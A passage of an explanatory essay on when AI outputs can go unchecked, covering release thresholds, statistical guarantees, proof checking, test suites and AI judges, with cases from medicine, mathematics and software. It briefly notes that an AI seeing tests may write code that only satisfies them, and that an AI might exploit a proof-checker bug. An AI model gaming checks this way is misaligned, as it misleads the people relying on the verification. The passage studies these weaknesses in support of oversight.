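This was a good answer to the request for an immediate stop, but it didn't address the board's main worry. The pilot is meant to reach a stage where physicians do not review every renewal, and their involvement in phase one can't show that renewals will be safe without it. The officials did offer to show the board the data as it came in, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

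### Data the system does not see

The most damaging criticism concerns the entry gate. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine in August that nothing in the public documents shows that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes them as writing, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The drug list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which require blood tests for safe use.

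In the leaky-gate formula, a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail is outside the group of stable patients the pilot is meant for. If she doesn't know her kidneys are failing, she answers every question correctly and the gate admits her. The physicians in phase one may not notice either, because the five-month results rest on their judgement of the information the AI gathered. Neither g nor e_out would show up in the agreement rate, however many cases the physicians reviewed.

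The state had considered this problem before the article appeared. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) conceded that a full health record can support a better decision, and that this matters most for chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it decided not to require access to records. It said Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and should write down the reason if they decline both.

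The office's best argument compared the pilot with current practice. Physicians covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed without asking the prescriber. Requiring a record would also exclude many of the people the pilot could help most, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Going without medicine is also dangerous, and the memo cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States from patients not taking medicines as prescribed.

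These serious points count against comparing the AI with an ideal physician who has read everything, but they don't fully justify the decision. An emergency refill covers a gap until the patient can reach a doctor, whereas the pilot gives patients a routine way to go without one for a while. The office itself wrote that hurried refill queues contribute to medication errors, which makes them a poor standard to match.

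The office also argued that the list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. The memo lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it later proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban should have current laboratory results on file before a renewal, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of their first renewal. If those medicines need such tests, the list did not exclude every drug that needs routine monitoring, contrary to what the office believed. The state has since removed the heart-rhythm medicine flecainide and the sedative butalbital from the list.

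The proposed tests are still the right kind of fix, and they partly answer the criticism in JAMA Internal Medicine. A rule can't act on a kidney result the system never received, but it's easy to program one that sends the case to a physician when the system has no kidney test from the past year. This would lower the automation rate, perhaps by a lot, because many patients have no recent test that Doctronic can obtain.

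The state could also directly estimate how often the missing data mattered. It could draw a random sample of renewals that both the AI and Doctronic's physicians had approved, ask those patients for permission to obtain their full records, and have outside physicians use the records to judge the renewals again. The estimate would be the share they reversed. It would be imperfect, because patients who agreed might differ from those who refused, but it would help answer a question that agreement rates can't.

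## Releasing some outputs unchecked and sending the rest to people

An entry gate tests an invoice before the sorter tries to code it, so it turns away easy invoices along with hard ones. The company's gate sends all 1,000 of each month's invoices from new suppliers to the bookkeepers, although the sorter would have coded 845 of them correctly. A release rule works after the sorter has given its answer. If the rule can pick out answers that are very likely to be right, the bookkeepers can stop coding those invoices.

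### Scoring each output

Researchers call this method *selective prediction*. The system scores how likely each output is to be right and releases those above a threshold. The score can be the probability the model assigns to its own answer, or it can come from a separate verifier.

Two numbers describe a release rule: the automation rate, which is the share of outputs it releases unchecked, and the error rate among those outputs. Either is easy to improve if the other is ignored. For example, a rule can rarely make a mistake by releasing only one invoice in a thousand, or save the most work by releasing everything.

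The company can measure both cheaply, because its bookkeepers already code every invoice from a new supplier. For a month, it runs the sorter on the same invoices without acting on the answers, then compares the two. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Lowest score released | Invoices released | Errors among them | Automation rate | Error rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,000 | 155 | 100% | 15.5% |
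| 0.80 | 700 | 42 | 70% | 6.0% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 15 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out where to put the threshold if the scores are accurate probabilities. The best rule releases an output when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, is less than the cost of escalating it. In terms of the score, that means releasing it when

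score > 1 − (cost of escalation ÷ cost of an error)

Coding an invoice by hand costs $4 and an error on a new supplier's invoice costs $160 on average, so the threshold is 1 − 4/160, or 0.975. This calculation applies the earlier test of whether a check pays for itself to one invoice at a time, and assumes the bookkeeper is always right.

Chow's threshold works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of answers with a score of 0.90 are right, and likewise for every other score. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested this on two AI models, Jev and Laya. Much like the invoice sorter, these models choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. The task was to classify short requests by what the person wanted. When an error cost as much as ten human reviews, using Chow's threshold with Jev reduced the total cost to about a quarter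 of that of reviewing every request. One version of Laya was overconfident, and with its scores the same method saved only 1%. When an error cost as much as 100 reviews, using its scores cost three times as much as reviewing every request.

Rescaling Laya's scores against a set of marked answers helped, but when one error was counted as equal to 100 reviews, the method still did worse than reviewing everything. The more serious an error is, the closer the threshold for releasing an output unchecked moves to 1, where there are few mistakes to use in testing whether the scores are accurate.

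Even a well-calibrated score doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is correct. Jev gave 728 of its answers in Portuguese a probability that rounded to 1.00, and four of them were wrong, with nothing in the score to distinguish them from the other 724.

### Why a threshold picked by eye is unsafe

The obvious choice in the company's table, 0.95, releases 40% of the invoices with an observed error rate of exactly 1 in 100. That figure is weak evidence of the true error rate because it comes from only four errors in 400 invoices. Under the binomial bound used for validation samples, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%.

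How the company chose the threshold makes the problem worse. Someone who lowers a threshold until the observed error rate reaches the limit will tend to stop where luck has made the rate look acceptable. The true error rate there is about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

Brom and Weigang measured how often a threshold chosen from a sample misses its accuracy target. They treated 2,000 requests as the whole population, drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 from it, and in each sample chose the lowest threshold that seemed to meet the target. They then checked that threshold's true accuracy on all 2,000 requests. When the target was hard enough to matter, the chosen threshold missed it in 39% to 53% of samples.

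### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a method for choosing a threshold with a stated guarantee. It treats each possible release rule as a hypothesis to test:

1. Before looking at any results, the company writes down a list of candidate rules, such as the five in the table.
2. For each rule, it calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit of 1%. A small probability is evidence that the true rate is lower.
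3. It approves the rules for which that probability is small enough, after a correction for having tested several at once.
4. It uses whichever approved rule releases the most.

The correction is necessary because each of the five tests could approve a bad rule by chance. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed risk by the number of tests. If the company accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad rule, it must test each of the five rules at a 1% risk. To pass, a rule would then need 459 released invoices without an error, instead of the 299 it would need if tested alone. The 0.99 rule has only 300, so the company would approve none of the five rules.

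A second correction, *fixed-sequence testing*, sacrifices less statistical power. The company tests the rules in an order it set beforehand, strictest first, each at the full 5% significance level, and stops at the first failure. The 0.99 rule passes because its 300 checked invoices contained no errors, which would happen only 4.9% of the time if the true error rate were 1%. The 0.95 rule fails because its 400 checked invoices contained four errors, and the same error rate would produce four or fewer 63% of the time. The company therefore uses 0.99.

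This doesn't need a further correction because the company can approve a bad rule only if the first bad rule in the sequence passes its test. Suppose the 0.90 rule is the first with a true error rate above 1%. It has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, the testing stops before reaching any other bad rule.

The company is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of ending up with a rule whose true error rate is within its tolerance. With the 0.99 rule, the bookkeepers code 300 fewer invoices each month, which saves $1,200. If the true error rate were right at the limit, three errors at $160 each would reduce that saving by $480.

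Brom and Weigang compared Learn then Test with picking by eye in 190 evaluations. Picking by eye missed its accuracy target in clearly more than 5% of samples in 147 of the evaluations, while Learn then Test did so in none. However, Learn then Test lowered the automation rate, by amounts that varied a lot. With a 99% accuracy target on Portuguese requests, Jev's automation rate fell from 85% to 34%. The rate for a version of Laya trained on similar requests, which was more accurate to begin with, fell only from 95% to 85%.

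### A workflow that can try again

In many AI workflows, one model writes an answer, a second scores it and points out problems, and the first revises it until the score is high enough or the attempts run out. The release rule then has two settings, the score an answer must reach and the number of attempts allowed.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, extend the Learn then Test approach to these workflows. They tried it on questions about company financial reports, many of which require finding the right year and business unit in several tables and then doing a calculation. Their method has five steps:

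1. The organisation lists its candidate rules. In the study there were 30, combining three minimum scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) with limits of one to ten attempts.
2. It runs the workflow on pilot tasks. For each task it picks one of the three minimum scores at random and lets the AI continue until an answer reaches that score or ten attempts have failed.
3. An expert judges each answer that reached the score. If it did so on the third attempt, that one judgement counts towards every rule with the same minimum score and a limit of three or more attempts.
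4. The organisation applies a binomial test to each rule and corrects for testing 30. The correction, a version of Holm's method, starts with the rule that has the strongest evidence and holds it to the strictest standard, then relaxes the standard slightly for each rule that follows until one fails.
5. Among the approved rules, it picks the one with the highest automation rate. If it approves none, people handle every task.

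Cho and Sun set the error tolerance at 5% and accepted a 10% risk of approving a rule that exceeded it. The AI was right on 54% of its first attempts and 89% of its tenth, so releasing every final answer would have meant an error rate of about 11%. They repeated the whole procedure 30 times for each number of expert judgements and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 other questions:

| Expert judgements | Average automation rate | Error rate among released |
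|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The average automation rate rises steadily as judgements are added, but no single organisation would see a steady rise. Almost all the successful runs chose the same rule, which requires a perfect score of 1.00 and allows ten attempts. That rule releases 25% of answers, and 1.20% of those are wrong. With 1,000 judgements, only 3 of the 30 runs had enough evidence to approve it, and the other 27 approved nothing. With 5,000 judgements, 29 runs approved it. The AI was equally good in both cases, and the extra judgements only made it more likely that an organisation would have enough evidence to approve the rule.

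Five thousand judgements is a lot to show that an error rate of 1.2% is below 5%. The number was high partly because most of the judgements concerned other rules. Answers reached the two lower scores more than three times as often as they reached 1.00, and experts judged all of them. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, at most one judgement in eight concerned the rule that was chosen. An organisation that already suspected the lower scores were too lenient could save much effort by leaving them off the list of rules to test.

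Judging answers is worthwhile only if there is enough work to automate. If judging an answer takes as long as doing the task, the AI has to take over 5,000 tasks to save the time spent on 5,000 judgements. At an automation rate of 25%, the organisation needs 20,000 tasks to recover that time.

Cho and Sun also tested rules that use no expert judgements and release an answer once it has scored well several times in a row, but these did much worse. Requiring scores of 0.90 or 0.95 automated 77% to 87% of the questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring a score of 1.00 three times in a row automated only 1.3% of the questions.

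The researchers in this study simulated the experts by marking the answers with the dataset's answer key and grading software, then correcting the results against the original reports. They dropped 377 questions whose correct answers they couldn't settle. A real organisation would have to handle such questions, and its experts would sometimes disagree about them, so its results would probably be somewhat worse.

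### Why stricter scores and more attempts may not help

Cho and Sun prove that raising the minimum score never increases the number of answers released, and that allowing more attempts never reduces it. They also show that the error rate among released answers follows no such rule.

A higher confidence threshold can raise the error rate among released answers if the wrong answers have some of the highest confidence scores. Suppose the sorter releases 100 invoices and gets five wrong because it confuses two suppliers with nearly identical logos, and all five have the highest confidence scores. Raising the threshold might hold back 50 correct invoices and none of the wrong ones, which would double the error rate from 5% to 10%. If the AI revises rejected answers, a higher threshold can also cause it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one that scores higher.

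More attempts give the AI more chances to fix a mistake, but also more chances to produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Cho and Sun saw both effects in a set of 1,676 harder questions. With a minimum score of 0.90, 13% of the answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 25% of those that first passed later. With a minimum of 1.00, 2 of about 32 answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 2 of 238 that passed later. The second comparison rests on only four errors, but it's enough to show that an organisation can't assume that answers from later attempts will be either more or less reliable.

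### What a guarantee costs

A good system can also fail to qualify. On the harder questions, the strictest rule had an error rate of about 1.5%, well within the 5% tolerance, yet none of the 30 runs approved it, even with 800 expert judgements. When Cho and Sun raised the tolerance to 10%, 22 of the 30 runs approved it.

The number of judgements needed depends mainly on the gap between the true error rate and the tolerance. The uncertainty in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the gap requires about four times as many judgements. In Cho and Sun's simulations, a gap of five percentage points required 600 judgements and a gap of one point required 16,300. They also prove that no other method can avoid this growth, however it chooses which answers to have judged.

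A guarantee for all outputs together can hide a group for which the system does badly, as the 2% average for all invoices hid the 15.5% for new suppliers. An organisation can instead ask for a separate guarantee for each group. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many marked examples this takes. They assumed a tolerance of 10%, a 5% risk of wrongly approving any group, and a wish to have an 80% chance of approving each group that deserves it:

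| Groups | True error rate | Released examples needed in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

Going from one group to fifty multiplies the number of marked examples needed per group by only 2.5, though the total is more than a hundred times as large. If the AI's true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, the number needed rises by another factor of 30. Making the AI more accurate can therefore be an easier way to get a guarantee than marking more examples.

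The invoice company's tolerance is ten times stricter, so it needs about ten times as many marked examples. If it wanted separate guarantees for fifty groups of known suppliers, each with a true error rate of 0.5%, it would need about 5,000 marked invoices per group. The total would be 250,000, more than it receives in two years.

The company could merge small groups until each has enough examples. Priye and colleagues found that a planner who knew the true error rates could choose merges that brought much more of the work under a guarantee. A planner who had to estimate those rates from data gained far less, only slightly more than from merging at random. Merging also brings back the original problem, because a guarantee for a merged group may not hold for each small group inside it. The company may do better to escalate every case from a small but important group, such as patients with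 a rare condition.

### Test items that resemble each other

All these tests treat each marked output as separate evidence, but a sorter can repeat its mistakes on invoices from the same supplier.

Statisticians measure this with the *design effect*. If each supplier sends m invoices and the correlation between errors on invoices from the same supplier is ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

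The *effective sample size* is the number of invoices divided by the design effect. Suppose the 300 invoices released by the 0.99 rule came from 60 suppliers who sent five each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 300 invoices carry about as much information as 100 unrelated ones. With no errors in 100, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, so the company should not have approved the rule.

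In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in tests of AI agents. People often have to read the record of an agent's work to find out whether it completed its task, and researchers would like an AI judge to do some of that reading. The test sets usually contain many attempts at the same few tasks. One set had 512 attempts at 32 web tasks, but the correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.80, so the set was worth about 39 independent attempts.

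On that set, a rule that let the AI judge decide 98% of cases, with an error tolerance of 20%, passed a standard test that did not account for the correlation. Gan and colleagues checked the rule by repeatedly drawing 32 tasks at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the error rate each time. The error rate exceeded the tolerance in 17.5% of draws, although the test was supposed to limit that risk to 5%.

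Their remedy uses the same redrawing in the test itself. For each candidate threshold, it redraws whole tasks many times and approves the threshold only if the error rate stays within tolerance in nearly every draw. With a tolerance of 10%, this method let a small AI judge reject about 30% of attempts in one large set and 59% in another without a person reading them. On tasks held back for a final check, fewer than 4% of those rejections were wrong. Simpler corrections, such as using one attempt per task, were safe but did not approve any threshold.

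The 17.5% figure is less conclusive evidence against the standard test than it appears. When Gan and colleagues simulated data with known true error rates, they couldn't make the standard test fail, even in cases designed to break it. Their own method is also an approximation, with no proof that it works for small samples. It is particularly weak for very accurate systems, because if a sample contains no errors, every redraw from it contains none, and the method approves the rule however small the sample is. The invoice company therefore could not use the method on its 300 clean invoices, and would do better to keep marking until it had covered several hundred suppliers.

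### Limits that no threshold removes

A release rule can only sort outputs using information in the inputs. Suppose some invoices say only "services", and 60% of those belong under consulting and 40% under repairs. No sorter can get more than 60% of them right, and no threshold can separate the ones it got right from the ones it got wrong. Brom and Weigang prove a general version of this. Their result also explains why a prescription chatbot without kidney results can't identify the patients whose kidneys are failing. It helps to supply more information, such as the purchase order, or to ask an easier question, such as which department should pay.

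The guarantees also hold only for inputs like those in the sample. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on English requests with a target of 95% accuracy, and it met the target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Ordinary typing mistakes also pushed accuracy below the target. Even when they repeated the original test with newly collected requests, the cautious methods, including Learn then Test, missed their targets in two of six cases.

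### AI triage in Swedish breast screening

Most studies of release rules count errors against an answer key. The MASAI trial in Sweden could measure what happened to the people screened, because a cancer missed at screening is often found later.

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, or breast X-ray, in Swedish screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this method or to one that used AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

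The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

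ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That is too strong, because the difference comes from 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and it did show that, though with little room to spare. The higher share of cancers found at screening is better evidence of a benefit.

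This is strong evidence that a score can direct people's attention well, but it isn't evidence for leaving scans unread, since at least one radiologist read every scan. It also doesn't separate the effect of the triage from that of the marks on the images. The marks may have helped a single radiologist find cancers she would otherwise have missed.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, on earlier mammograms, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. This suggests that the remaining reader mattered, because about 13% of those cancers would have gone unnoticed at that screening if nobody had read the scans that scored 1 to 9. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, so a score of 10 means something different in each version.

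A Spanish trial with about 31,000 women went further and included a strategy in which no person read the scans that AI rated low-risk. France's Institut national du cancer reports that this cut radiologists' work by 63.6%, more than is possible if one of the two readers still sees every scan. The strategy also found more cancers, 7.3 per 1,000 women compared with 6.3. But it called back 14.8% more women for further tests, and the trial could not show that this was acceptably close to the usual rate. Radiologists also read all the scans in the standard way for comparison, so the women were not relying on the AI alone.

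## Having software check the output

A release rule holds back doubtful answers using a score that only estimates whether an answer is right. For some tasks, a verifier can check the answer itself and determine whether it is right, or at least rule out some errors. It can also check every output, whereas bookkeepers can check only a few hundred invoices.

This works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding the two large primes that multiply to a given 300-digit number is very hard, but a laptop can confirm them with one multiplication. The essay *Automation and Validation* repeats a saying that "whatever you can validate, you can automate". How much a pass is worth depends on the kind of verifier:

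| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | The checker's core, the axioms, and the match between the formal statement and the intended one |
| Tests and consistency checks | The output is right in the cases tested, or breaks none of the rules checked | That untested cases behave like the tested ones |
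| AI judge | Another model rated the output as good | That the judge's good ratings go with right answers on this kind of task |

### A proof that nobody read

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Yet the next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities behind the checking software, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

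They could do so because Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Writing such proofs used to take too long for most mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, at 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. By September 2026, Anthropic's AI could write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

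The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed four things about the Riemann proof:

1. The statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had already vetted it.
2. The files compile. Dozens of people ran the whole proof through Lean without errors.
3. The proof is a proof of that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge proved with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
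4. The steps are valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted them.

A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks the steps. The slides *Lean*, by the language's creator Leo de Moura, give a simple example. To prove that 3 is odd, someone has to supply a whole number k for which 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel does the sum and accepts the proof if k = 1, but rejects it if k = 2, because the result is 5. It does the same check whether k came from a professor, an AI or a guess.

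So nobody had to know how often Claude makes mistakes in mathematics. Even if Claude were wrong most of the time, the accepted proofs would be sound as long as the kernel rejected the bad ones. A reliabilist would say that the checker's reliability is now the one worth measuring.

The kernel can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead of proving it. Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless somebody asked it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, that guards against it. Con-leche has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The Riemann proof could be wrong only if con-leche and several other checkers all missed an error in it.

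People must also check the *axioms*, the assumptions a proof takes as given. Lean lets an author declare anything to be an axiom, including the theorem they are supposed to prove, so a proof can pass the kernel and still be worthless. To catch this, people can have Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. One is the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use routinely.

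*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks with the same result. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six kernels in Rubinstein's tests. Mathematicians may one day read that version, but their understanding of the proof is still far behind their certainty that it is correct. Rubinstein's draft explanation of the original proof is 265 pages long and relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Someone who only needs the Riemann hypothesis to be true can rely on it now, without waiting for an explanation of why it is true.

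### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

No checker can confirm that the theorem in the file is the one people had in mind, so a person has to read the formal statement. In ordinary words, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a reader must understand to know what the release proved, including its results about related functions. Reading those is much easier than reading 17 million lines, though they also rely on Mathlib's definitions.

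Even experts make mistakes in a statement this short. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount that their first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude s = 1. The zeta function is undefined there, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so their construction had assigned it an arbitrary one. If that value had been zero, the formal statement would have been trivially false. Two colleagues noticed the omission. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the mistake did no harm.

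A mistake that makes a formal statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because a proof of the easy statement will pass the check, while a false statement can't be proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so any attempted proof will fail.

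*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an AI had to translate a school mathematics problem, whose answer is 129, into Lean. The AI wrote that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. Lean proved this correctly, but the translation had dropped the problem's condition. Lean would also have proved the same statement with 130 in place of 129.

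Proofs can also establish less than a reader assumes. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the results. For about 38 of those, the code did not include the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, the Lean file for a proposed proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves only a corollary. A reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem would be wrong in roughly one case in eight.

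The reading gets harder as the subject gets more specialised. The company Axiom has formalised a huge theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. Stating it takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, which an AI wrote. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

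Engineers can prove things about software in the same way, but the same problem is worse for them because the real world has no agreed definitions. *Automation and Validation* describes aircraft collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof of correctness. The proof assumed two objects flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. The invoice company could usefully have an AI prove that its payment program never pays more than the invoice total. The AI could not prove that the sorter picks the right account, because nobody has defined in formal logic what counts as a repair.

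### Tests cover only the cases tested

Most businesses therefore use weaker checks. The simplest are consistency checks, which test something that must be true if the output is right. For example, the items on an invoice should add up to its total, and the account number should exist. If a check fails, something is wrong, but passing is only weak evidence that the output is right, because the sums still balance when the sorter codes a repair bill as rent.

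A *test* runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the known right answer. Suppose a program calculates a late fee from two whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs. Trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years, even if somebody could supply the right answers. Programmers instead test perhaps 50 pairs and assume the program handles the others similarly.

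A short program that handles 50 varied test cases usually follows a general rule, so it is often reasonable to assume that it will handle other cases too. By the rule of three, 50 passes on randomly drawn real cases would put an upper bound of about 6% on the error rate. The rule doesn't apply to tests that programmers choose by hand, so passing those gives no such bound. An AI that can see the tests may also write code that satisfies them and does little else.

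In a study published in March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much automated tests can miss. It used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI tries to fix a reported fault in a real open-source program and an automated grader runs tests on the fix. Four maintainers of three of these programs reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether each change came from an AI or a person.

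Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR treated 68% as a full score, so an AI with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader.

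Maintainers refused some changes because they failed to fix the fault or broke something else, but refused others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A company that only wants a working program might not mind wordy or unconventional code, at least until somebody has to alter it. The AI also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise a change after comments. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are now more than a year old, so current models would probably do better.

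A failed test was better evidence than a passed one. The maintainers looked at a few changes that the grader had rejected, covering 27 faults, and found only one fault for which it had rejected a good fix. That may not hold elsewhere. OpenAI warns that the tests attached to open-source changes can be too strict, because their writers had one particular solution in mind. OpenAI had already stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of growing contamination, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training, so a high score could reflect memory.

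### Shipping code that no person reviews

Some companies already rely on automated checks alone. One team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, forbids people to write or review code. According to StrongDM, people decide what the software should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter. AI agents then write the code, test it and revise it until it works. McCarthy (2026) adds in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room to improve.

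The safeguards are more careful than the rules suggest. The notes *Software Factory paradigm* describe three of them:

- The team writes *scenarios*, stories of what a user does from start to finish, and stores them where the coding agents cannot see them.
- It runs the software through these scenarios many times and measures the share of runs that would satisfy the user, instead of recording a single pass or fail.
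- Agents build working copies of outside services such as Slack and Okta, so the team can test as often as it likes without disturbing the real ones.

Hiding the scenarios is the best of these ideas. An agent that cannot see a test cannot write code to fit it, so the scenarios work much like a validation sample. Repeated runs also give an error rate, while an ordinary test gives only a pass or fail. But daily.dev reports that language models judge whether each run was satisfactory, and agents built the copies of outside services. If the copy of Okta accepts an expired password and the real one doesn't, the code may pass every scenario and still fail with customers.

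Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, calls the ban on human review the most interesting of the rules and asks how it could be sensible, given the "inhuman mistakes" language models make. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the practice upends how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. It's harder to say who was careless if no one wrote or read the faulty line.

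Security software is particularly hard to check this way. Scenarios describe what users do, and a satisfaction rate of 99.9% might be excellent for users. But an attacker looks for the one input that no scenario describes, then uses it every time. Human reviewers also miss many such flaws, so the method should be compared with the reviewers StrongDM would otherwise employ. Testing with hired or automated attackers would be more relevant than adding more user scenarios.

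Other companies appear to have become warier of relying on automated checks. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology site VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% said they let some changes go live on automated checks alone or were building towards this within a year. In August, 56% said so, made up of 32% that already allowed it for certain low-risk agents or changes and 24% that were preparing to. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

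A fall of 19 points in a month is too sudden to take at face value. The two surveys questioned different groups of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, with 140 people in the August group. More of the August group made the final decisions on buying AI, though the share also fell among final decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. The results are better evidence that opinion is divided than that it has changed.

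In the same August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release had seen at least one feature or agent pass the tests and then fail in front of customers in the past year. That is the share of respondents who saw any such failure, which can be high even when few releases fail. If each release has a 0.5% chance of such a failure, a company that makes 200 releases a year has a 63% chance of at least one. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does and how quickly the company can undo it.

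### AI judges can share the errors they look for

Many outputs, such as summaries and customer replies, can't be checked with a proof or a test, so companies often use a second AI model to judge them. A good rating does not by itself establish that an output is good. The company has to compare the model's ratings with people's ratings of the same outputs, just as it would test any other rule for releasing outputs.

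A model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

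Suppose the invoice company has a second model code the 1,000 invoices from new suppliers and releases only those on which the two models agree. Each model gets 155 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 24 invoices. If ambiguous invoices mislead both, they might both be wrong on 100. In either case, suppose they pick the same wrong account 60% of the time:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
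|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 714 | 790 |
| Both pick the same wrong account | 14 | 60 |
| Models disagree, so a bookkeeper decides | 272 | 150 |
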